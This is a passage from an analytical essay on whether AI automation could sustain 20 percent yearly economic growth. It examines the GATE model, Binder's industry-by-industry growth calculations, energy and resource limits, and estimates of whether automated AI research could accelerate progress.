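Growth in GATE also requires less ordinary capital than the simple investment formula suggests. In the model, the world's capital is 450 trillion dollars and its output is 110 trillion, a ratio of 4.1. With GATE's depreciation rate of 6.5 percent, the simple formula would require investing 108 percent of output for 20 percent growth, which is impossible. But in GATE, extra AI workers can partly substitute for factories and buildings. Output could rise 6.2-fold in a decade with only a 1.6-fold rise in ordinary capital, if the combined labour of people and AI rose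 about 13-fold.

GATE makes a generous assumption by setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and ordinary capital at 1, while most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are well below that. At a lower elasticity, a 13-fold rise in labour would increase output much less unless ordinary capital, such as factories, grew with it.

GATE includes an extra cost for building quickly. Under its default settings, investment equal to a quarter of the capital stock in one year costs an eighth more than the equipment itself. Adding this cost to the simple formula raises the investment needed for 20 percent growth from 87.5 to 98 percent of output if the capital stock is 3.5 times annual output, and from 25 to 28 percent if the two are equal.

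### The 25 trillion dollars

According to Potlogea and Ho, the best plan in the GATE model would have been to invest 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The world's workers earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and full automation would turn much of that into income for the owners of AI. Achieving full automation even a few years sooner would therefore justify an enormous expense. The five largest spenders invested 381 billion dollars in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the model's figure.

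Either investors are missing a huge opportunity or the model is wrong about something investors can see. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, including fear of regulation or special taxes, uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work, and benefits that go to competitors instead of the firm that pays for the research. They think the gap is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit they can't fully explain it.

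They also tested the model with three added obstacles: research spending counts for only a tenth of its value, investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks and still becomes explosive near full automation. The first two obstacles together lower the best initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending.

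The results also depend heavily on other settings. The default requirement for full automation comes from a 2020 estimate based partly on comparisons with the human brain, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 operations plausible, a 100-million-fold range. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reports growth of roughly 6 to 60 percent a year during the period of automation, or 2 to 20 times the recent 3 percent.

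GATE's developers don't treat its output as a forecast. Potlogea and Ho call its 23 percent figure for 2027 "far too aggressive to be plausible". Cunningham reports that Erdil, the lead author, has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Epoch AI recommends using the model to study how investment and automation reinforce each other, and puts much less trust in the numbers.

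The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praises its treatment of hardware and software but doubts its assumption that the relationship between people and AI would stay fixed. AI systems that begin as assistants to experienced workers might later replace or supervise them. Golub thinks allowing for this could change many of the model's predictions.

GATE also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which makes its growth rates too low. But software in the model can replace every kind of worker, including builders and nurses, without any need for robots, which probably makes the rates too high.

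## Could factories, mines and power plants expand that fast?

Robots that could do every job would still have to come out of factories, and factories need steel, electricity and machine tools. The investment formula in the previous section treats all of this as a single quantity, capital. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does the calculation industry by industry. Binder, a physicist by training, is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the US funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In the first part, Binder assumes that machines do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

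### An economy that copies itself

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other industry in a year. For each dollar's worth of aluminium, for example, it lists how much electricity, ore and machining the smelters bought. The US government surveys businesses every five years to build these tables, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

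A toy economy with 150 identical machines and no workers shows how such data give a growth rate. Each machine in a factory makes one new machine a year, and every two factory machines need one machine in a power plant to supply their electricity. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If people consume nothing, the economy can put 100 machines in factories and 50 in power plants. The factories make 100 new machines a year, of which 15 replace worn-out ones and 85 are additional. The economy therefore grows by 85 ÷ 150, or 57 percent a year, and can keep doing so if it adds factories and power plants in the same proportion.

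Now suppose households use the electricity from 105 of the 150 machines. That leaves 45 for growth, 30 in factories and 15 in power plants. They make 30 machines, half of which replace worn-out ones, so the economy grows by 10 percent with the same technology. If household use stays at this level and every additional machine goes into growth, the rate rises to 14 percent in the second year, nearly 20 in the third and 26 in the fourth, and eventually approaches 57 percent.

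Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries. For each product:

output = amount used up in making other products + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

A computer finds the highest growth rate at which the supply of every product meets the need for it, and the mix of industries that rate requires. This maximum is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. The calculation assumes that people consume nothing.

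### The growth rates

Binder then adds more realistic costs one at a time. The table gives log growth rates, with yearly percentages in brackets.

| Costs included | Plants used as they are now | Plants running round the clock, with normal downtime | Plants running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 (84%) | 0.85 (134%) | 1.38 (297%) |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 (75%) | 0.79 (120%) | 1.26 (253%) |
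| + costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (67%) | 0.70 (101%) | 1.20 (232%) |
| + construction delays | 0.45 (57%) | 0.59 (80%) | 0.95 (159%) |
| + consumption | 0.23 (26%) | 0.32 (38%) | 0.57 (77%) |

Growth of 20 percent a year corresponds to a log rate of 0.182. Before accounting for consumption, even the lowest rate in the table is more than twice that. After accounting for consumption, the lowest rate is only about a quarter above 0.182. The last column is a theoretical limit, because machines need time to cool down and be repaired.

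Binder models consumption using a household much like Korinek and Suh's. The results imply that the household reinvests a little over half of net output, which is what remains after replacing worn-out capital. Growth is roughly the maximum growth rate multiplied by this reinvested share. Growth of 20 percent would therefore require reinvesting about 40 percent of net output if the maximum is 0.45, or about 31 percent if it is 0.59. Americans now consume around four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

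Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since the calculation assumes full automation.

### Why the capital-output ratio gives a lower answer

At the previous section's ratio of 3.5, the economy can grow at most 24 percent a year, even if people consume nothing (100 ÷ 3.5, minus 5 for wear). Binder's starting figure of 84 percent corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.4 or 1.5.

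Most of the gap comes from differences in what the economy produces. An economy growing at its maximum rate builds hardly any homes, shops or hospitals, which make up much of today's capital.

The higher growth rates therefore describe an economy that mostly expands its own industrial capacity. When Binder adds consumption, the formula treats consumer goods as needing no more capital to produce than machinery. If people wanted 20 percent more housing every year, the ratio would move back towards 3.5 and they would have to save much more.

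### The mix of industries

To grow at its maximum rate, the US economy would have to look very different. These are the largest changes Binder finds, with robots and computers counted:

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
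| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | almost none | 1.4% |
| Data centres | not listed | 0.5% |

The first six industries would grow from about 10 percent of output today to 62 percent. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because prices would change along the way.

Growth of 20 percent would require a smaller shift. If two fifths of the economy had the maximum-growth mix and the rest kept today's, construction would be about 11 percent of output, primary metals 3 percent and machinery 7.5 percent, which is still nearly seven times machinery's current share.

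### How long the shift would take

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an economy of 71 industries in which a planner steers investment towards the fastest-growing mix while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but these industries start so small that this adds little to total output. Energy grows most slowly because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

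| | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 20% a year | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Plants used as now, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Round the clock, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Round the clock, half-year delays, 50% of GDP saved | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Round the clock, one-year delays, 30% of GDP saved | 6.7 | more than 10 |

If new plants take half a year to start work and the country saves half of its GDP, energy output grows by an average of about 17 percent a year until it first doubles, then overtakes the path of steady 20 percent growth. So the economy could average 20 percent growth over a decade but grow more slowly in the early years. With one-year delays and 30 percent of GDP saved, energy output grows by an average of only 11 percent a year until it first doubles. If the country saved 20 percent, about what it invests now, that doubling would take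 nearly six years even if every new plant started work immediately.

Binder finds that converting existing buildings and equipment, as the US did in the Second World War, would save a few months at most. Most of today's capital is either housing or already in use making things people need.

All these timings start when machines can already do all the work. They could be longer if investors are slow to respond, or shorter if the economy has built many of the necessary factories by then.

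### Would the robots be cheap enough?

Binder assumes a humanoid robot costs 30,000 dollars. Humanoids now generally cost in the low hundreds of thousands, partly because companies make so few. Some are much cheaper, such as a child-sized model that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells for about 13,500 dollars. Tesla is reportedly aiming for 20,000 dollars for its full-size Optimus. Robots use much the same kinds of parts as cars, so Binder expects mass production to lower their cost in a similar way.

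If labour costs 30 dollars an hour, a robot that works round the clock replaces about 263,000 dollars of it a year. A 30,000-dollar robot would then pay for itself in six weeks. A 200,000-dollar robot would take nine months, which is still an excellent investment, so whether a robot can do the work matters more than its price.

Binder accepts that current robots may lack the dexterity and intelligence needed, but thinks an AI that could do every remote job could also control a robot. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple metal hooks. These examples suggest that crude hands are good enough for a lot of skilled work, but they don't show that such hands would be fast enough, since firms used remote control mainly where a person couldn't go.

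Robots wouldn't have to do every task, since displaced workers could move to the remaining ones. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. A decade of 20 percent growth would multiply output about sixfold, so people could still be doing about one task in six, provided they could all learn the work.

With plants running round the clock, Binder's model requires more than 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Factories worldwide installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, mostly arms fixed in place, and the number in use has recently doubled about every six years. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, with output doubling every 10 to 16 months. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson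 and Hadshar (2025) also estimate a doubling time of about a year under full automation.

### Would there be enough computing?

Each automated worker also needs computing power. Binder uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match a human brain. A server with eight current AI chips performs about 30 times as many. It also runs all year, while a person works about 2,000 hours, so one server could replace about 130 workers. The server and its share of the data centre cost 425,000 dollars, or about 3,300 dollars per worker replaced.

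Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If each machine worker needed 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, it would cost about $330,000. By the previous section's formula for machine workers, 20 percent growth would then take more than the economy's entire output. Binder acknowledges that very high computing costs could greatly slow growth, but expects those costs to fall quickly.

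In a milder test, Binder makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive. Growth falls to 0.33 if plants run as they do now and 0.46 if they run round the clock, before the first table's later reductions for mining, delays and consumption. If those lower growth by the same proportions as before, the rates end up at about 0.14 and 0.19, or roughly 15 and 20 percent a year.

Chips might be in short supply even if they are affordable. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggests advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because their production is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required and that expanding the industry can make up for longer waits, but admits that a chip bottleneck might not show up in the tables because they group chips into a larger industry. A shortage in 2023 supports the reader's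 concern. According to the consultancy McKinsey, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC couldn't package AI chips fast enough to meet demand, and buyers reportedly waited up to 11 months for a finished server.

The model also excludes new trade, so the US would have to make everything that growth required, including the most advanced chips. A single country could grow faster by importing machine tools, which it would need in huge numbers at the start, but the whole world can't do that. Other industrial countries would face similar limits. With free labour and less detailed tables, Binder finds maximum rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, compared with 0.54 for the US. This range leaves out Ireland and the UK because of problems with their data.

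### How much delays would slow growth

While a factory is under construction, the materials in it produce nothing. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model of this, in which every new piece of capital takes the same time to come into use:

growth × e^(growth × delay) = growth without the delay

Suppose plants run round the clock, mining and energy cost more as in the first table, and the economy reinvests half its net output. Without delays, it would grow at a log rate of 0.35. By the formula, a one-year delay lowers this to 0.27, and a 3.6-year delay lowers it to 0.182, or 20 percent a year. Builders add materials gradually, so the average piece of capital waits about half the construction time before it is used. The economy could therefore still grow 20 percent a year if projects took about seven years to build.

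Most factories take one or two years to build, and Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. Construction is fast enough, but waiting for equipment, permits or a grid connection can take longer. In the third part, Binder removes all time spent on regulation. Binder also leaves out backlogs for equipment such as turbines and transformers, because they reflect the length of the queue rather than the time needed to make the equipment. Leaving out the backlogs is reasonable once the factories that make turbines have expanded, but during the first few years the queue could well determine how fast new plants are built.

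In the third part, Binder also allows firms to adopt methods that suit a world of cheap robots. For example, they can do without offices, build machines that cost less but wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. The maximum rate rises to between 1 and 2, before any consumption. These changes would leave more room for delays, although Binder is less sure of several of them than of the original estimate.

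### What data centres show about electricity

Data centres are well funded and are among the fastest-growing users of electricity. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds" (Enlit World, April 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). That implies growth of 15.6 percent a year.

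The IEA says slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth. Planned data centres in Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than the local grids can supply.

Expanding the whole electricity supply at 20 percent a year would be much harder. The world uses about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, so it would have to add 6,200 in the first year. Data centres are on course to add about 100 a year. The IEA's projection assumes current government policies and human builders, so it is weak evidence about what robots could do after full automation, but better evidence against 20 percent growth before 2030.

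Output could grow faster than electricity use if machines became more efficient. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) finds, in a model of the US, that electricity demand doesn't rise in proportion to AI use, and depends on how quickly computing becomes more efficient and how users respond. Steel melting has less room for efficiency gains than computing does.

### Metals and fuel

Metals would probably slow growth only a little. Miners have already used up many of the best copper deposits, and the average copper content of the ore they dig has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take twice as much equipment as it does now if the economy were five times its present size. But iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. More expensive metals lower the maximum growth rate by about 0.02.

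Oil is a much bigger problem. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of the roughly 1,500 billion that remain. An economy five times the present size would need at least 2,500 billion barrels. At 20 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that size in less than nine years, so it would have to replace most of its oil within the decade. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but relying on them would cause severe climate change.

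Switching to electricity would slow growth more than the first table suggests. In that table, costlier mining and energy lower the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.70. When Binder models full electrification directly, at costs projected for 2030, the rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. If delays and consumption then reduce these rates in the same proportions as before, growth would be about 0.23 (26 percent a year) with nuclear power and 0.21 (23 percent a year) with solar.

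That leaves little room for anything else to go wrong. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. If robots and computing also cost ten times as much, growth on solar power would be only about 13 percent a year unless people consumed less. The electrification estimates are also among the less certain ones, since they come from an appendix that Binder wrote with heavy help from the AI model Claude.

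Power plants also take energy to build. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses the term "energy payback time" for how long a system takes to produce the energy used to build it. For today's large solar installations, this is about a year. Expanding them by 20 percent a year would therefore use about 18 percent of their output, a substantial but manageable share.

### The limit set by sunlight

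Growth in energy use can't continue at 20 percent a year for very long. People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, or 8,700 times as much. If energy use grew by 20 percent a year, it would equal all that sunlight in about 50 years:

ln(8,700) ÷ 0.182 = 49.8

Better efficiency would delay this only slightly. If the energy needed per unit of output fell by 2 percent a year while output grew by 20 percent, this would take 56 years. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) doubt that even rapid efficiency gains would protect the environment, because people tend to respond to them by producing and consuming more.

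Heat would become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. After 23 years of 20 percent growth, energy use would be 66 times today's level and release about 2.6 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is slightly more than the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the atmosphere. Solar panels would add less heat than nuclear or fossil fuels, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight they capture anyway.

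These limits rule out many decades of 20 percent growth in energy use on Earth, but they hardly affect a single decade. After ten years, people would use about 124 terawatts, or 0.07 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Building the power plants would be harder, because in the tenth year alone the world would have to add about as much energy supply as it has in total today.

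## Could automated research keep growth at 20 percent?

Binder's self-copying economy mostly builds more of the machines that existed in 2017. Rich countries have instead grown by finding better machines and better ways to use them. Economists call any such improvement an idea, whether it is a drug, a battery chemistry or a way of organising a warehouse.

Lasting growth in income per person depends on ideas because any number of people can use the same one. Twice as many farmers need twice as many tractors, but they can all use the same improved tractor design. Without new ideas, diminishing returns to machines would eventually stop income per person from rising.

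Ideas have also become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so steady growth has required more and more researchers.

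### The idea production function

Growth models usually describe research with one equation:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, measured here by how productive it makes workers.
- R is research input, such as spending on scientists, equipment and computing.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. At 1, twice as much research finds twice as many ideas. Below 1, it finds fewer than that.
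- φ (phi) shows how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help and negative if the best finds are already gone.
- ν (nu) is a constant that sets the scale.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, ν × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). That rate stays constant only if the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom, so in the long run:

growth of ideas = λ ÷ (1 − φ) × growth of research

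In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research can expand. Korinek and colleagues' paper for the Anthropic Institute sets λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 2.86, based on estimates by Bloom and co-authors. A 1 percent rise in research input therefore raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35 percent in the long run. Without AI, research input in their model grows by 4.8 percent a year and ideas by 1.67 percent, both as log rates.

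### How much research 20 percent would need

Korinek and colleagues don't apply their equation to 20 percent growth, but the calculation is short:

1. Growth of 20 percent is 18.2 log points. The workforce supplies 0.3 of them, so ideas have to supply 17.9.
2. To keep ideas growing at that rate, research has to grow by 17.9 × 2.86 = 51 log points, or 67 percent a year.
3. Research also has to reach the right level first. With λ at 1, ideas grow in proportion to research, so raising their growth from 1.67 to 17.9 points takes an immediate 10.7-fold jump.

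The last column of the table measures research by the number of researchers the spending could hire. That number grows more slowly than spending because researchers' pay rises along with everyone else's.

| GDP growth a year | Jump in research at the start | Research growth a year after that | Equivalent number of researchers after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 4.9% | 1.4 times today's |
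| 5% | 2.7-fold | 14% | 6 times |
| 10% | 5.5-fold | 30% | 30 times |
| 20% | 10.7-fold | 67% | 300 times |

The United States has roughly 1.5 million researchers, and 300 times that would be more than its whole population. Money would run out even sooner, because research and development takes 3.5 percent of GDP. The initial jump would raise that to 37 percent, and after three years research would cost more than the entire GDP. Sustaining 20 percent growth from ideas would therefore require machines that do research far more cheaply than people can.

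The cost of research would have to keep falling, because the effect of a single large drop fades. If AI cut the cost of research by 90 percent overnight and research then grew at its usual rate, the same equation gives GDP growth of almost 19 percent at first, 13 percent a year later, 6 percent after five years and 4 percent after ten.

All these figures apply only if the whole increase in output per worker comes from ideas. While AI is still taking over tasks, part of the increase comes from automation. If half came from automation, research would have to grow by 29 percent a year instead of 67.

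### When AI improves AI

Costs could fall fastest in AI research, because AI systems can improve the software they run on. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI acts like a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least several million such researchers. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years.

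Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, written r. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers is fixed. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is above 1. The AI workforce then grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains.

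Published estimates of r for AI are much higher than the 0.35 for the whole economy. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though an older estimate for chess programs is 0.83. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes 28 percent less time than the one before at an r of 1.9, 11 percent less at 1.2, and 15 percent more at 0.83.

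Chan and colleagues calculate that, with returns (r) between 1.2 and 1.9, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The time depends on the starting point and on r. If software efficiency triples in the first year, a common estimate of its recent pace, the basic equation gives 1.7 years at an r of 1.9 but nearly five years at 1.2. In the slower case, software would have to become a million times as efficient, and nobody knows whether gains that large are possible.

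### Two conditions instead of one

Measuring AI research by the size of the workforce implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back the rest, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and both have to be above 1.

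Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92 log points) by the growth of research labour (0.86). The result is 1.07, just above the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability with time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the research work that still needed people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

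Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations that vary the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges reflect gaps in published data. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the weaker condition in 80 percent of simulations. Estimates of how fast efficiency has improved differ by a factor of ten.

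### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's AI, which automates only part of the work, could already sustain an acceleration. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The strength of the loop is a product of three numbers:

strength = return to research × extra research per index point × index points gained from better software

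Progress can keep accelerating without more staff or computers if the strength is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 index points for each log point of efficiency. To bring the strength to 1, each index point therefore has to make AI research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

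Between February 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's best models gained about 16 points, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of 9 percent per point, based on a fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain. They conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

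Changing the assumed growth rate of software efficiency can reverse this result. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate they cite, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold is about 7 percent, which the engineers' figure already exceeds. If efficiency rises only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is 42 percent. Like Tadepalli's results, this one depends mostly on how fast AI software has been improving, and the companies have the best data on that.

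### Why the loop can fade

Even a loop that starts above the threshold can drop below it. AI might improve only some of the steps in building a model, and the other steps would then limit overall progress. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already using half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could also limit automated research. Researchers test new methods on small models first, but a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. If useful tests have to grow with the largest models, a fixed number of computers would hold back even a huge AI workforce. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on this. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, though companies can keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

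### From better AI to economic growth

The loop described so far leaves out the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it. In its model, research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. For example, better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, output becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and 5 percent of research elsewhere is automated.

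The economic loop makes the threshold easier to reach. The AI research loop has a current strength of about 0.56, based on numbers from Cunningham and colleagues. Under their extended formula, growth could still accelerate if the loops through revenue and investment added another 0.44. They have no good estimate of that contribution and expect those loops to work more slowly, since companies have to earn or raise the money and then build data centres.

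Korinek and colleagues get an almost opposite result. In the most extreme of their scenarios, faster research adds just 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, and the difference comes from four assumptions:

- **The research budget.** In the Anthropic model, research is a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI. When AI makes GDP 32 percent larger, research grows by 32 percent too, far less than the tenfold jump that 20 percent growth requires.
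- **The cost of research.** Research uses the same mix of goods and work as the rest of the economy, including physical work that AI can't do. It never becomes much cheaper than everything else.
- **The feedback.** New ideas make workers more productive but don't improve AI. The scenarios set AI's progress in advance, so any gains from AI improving itself are already in those settings.
- **The time allowed.** A research budget 32 percent larger would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but that takes decades and the model stops at the start of 2030.

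Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of research's effect a probable lower bound and say their model can't produce an explosion. Because the model rules out the feedback loop, its 0.6 percent estimate is weak evidence against that loop. It is better evidence that research won't add much by 2030 if it stays as dependent on people and laboratories as it is now. The six-year result has the opposite weakness because it assumes software research is already fully automated, which no company has achieved.

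### Is AI already speeding up research?

AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

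These figures measure work, and research progress may speed up much less. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, a team would finish 1.35 times as fast. AI does help with the rest, but people still have to check results and wait for experiments. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported.

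Tests of AI's abilities show rapid improvement. The METR time horizons cited by Tadepalli have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report mixed results from companies' own tests of research skills. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025.

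OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, though they think the share is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. But a company can use much more AI without its research speeding up in proportion.

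Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far are too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

The evidence is consistent with a real but partial speed-up. It doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Almost all of it comes from software, where a computer can often check an answer within minutes.

### Medicine, energy and building

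Research in most other fields depends on physical experiments, which take time. A new drug takes roughly ten years to reach patients, and human trials account for six or seven of them. If AI found promising drugs instantly but trials took as long as before, each drug would reach patients only about 1.5 times as fast. Researchers could test many more drugs at once, so the number of new treatments each year could rise much further. That increase would come only after the first trials ended, and only if there were enough patients, doctors and factories.

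Energy and construction have similar delays. Engineers can simulate a new reactor or building material, but they still have to build a prototype and test how it ages. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and better AI could choose the rest more carefully. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback.

The weak-link formula gives a rough estimate of how much physical experiments could limit research. With an elasticity of 0.5, if experiments were half the cost of research and their number stayed the same, making all desk work free would only double research. For the 10.7-fold increase that 20 percent growth requires, experiments could make up no more than 9 percent of the cost. Much larger laboratory budgets or robots that ran laboratories would relax this limit.

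AI could therefore improve very quickly at AI research without bringing equally fast progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to help most with software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, which could include parts of chemistry.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. Automating research would speed up the jump in growth that comes from fully automating production, but might not cause it alone. For 20 percent growth, the most valuable result of automated AI research would probably be machines that can do physical work, including the experiments that other fields depend on.

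## Would people buy the extra output, would the law allow it, and would GDP record it?

Even machines that could do every job would raise GDP only if governments let firms use them, someone bought what they made, and statisticians recorded the output.

Moll and Imas raise most of these doubts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026). They expect AI to keep improving very fast and accept that growth above 10 percent is possible in theory, but they think it extremely unlikely in rich countries within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. Moll has also bet against 15 percent growth in US GDP per person in any year through 2033, on the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

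### Five assumptions

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

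If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 3 percent. But an AI that could do most jobs could probably do most research too, so the first and fifth are likely to hold or fail together. The fifth may not be necessary for a single decade of 20 percent growth, because output in Binder's industrial model can grow faster than that with 2017 production methods if machines do all the work.

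A gradual start would require faster growth later. Output would rise tenfold in 15 years if it grew by 16.6 percent a year. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average almost 25 percent over the next ten to reach the same level.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), published three years before the essay, is the most detailed reply to such doubts. It examines nine objections to growth of 30 percent a year and concludes that none is decisive. It puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so the paper and the essay could both be right.

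### How quickly automation would spread

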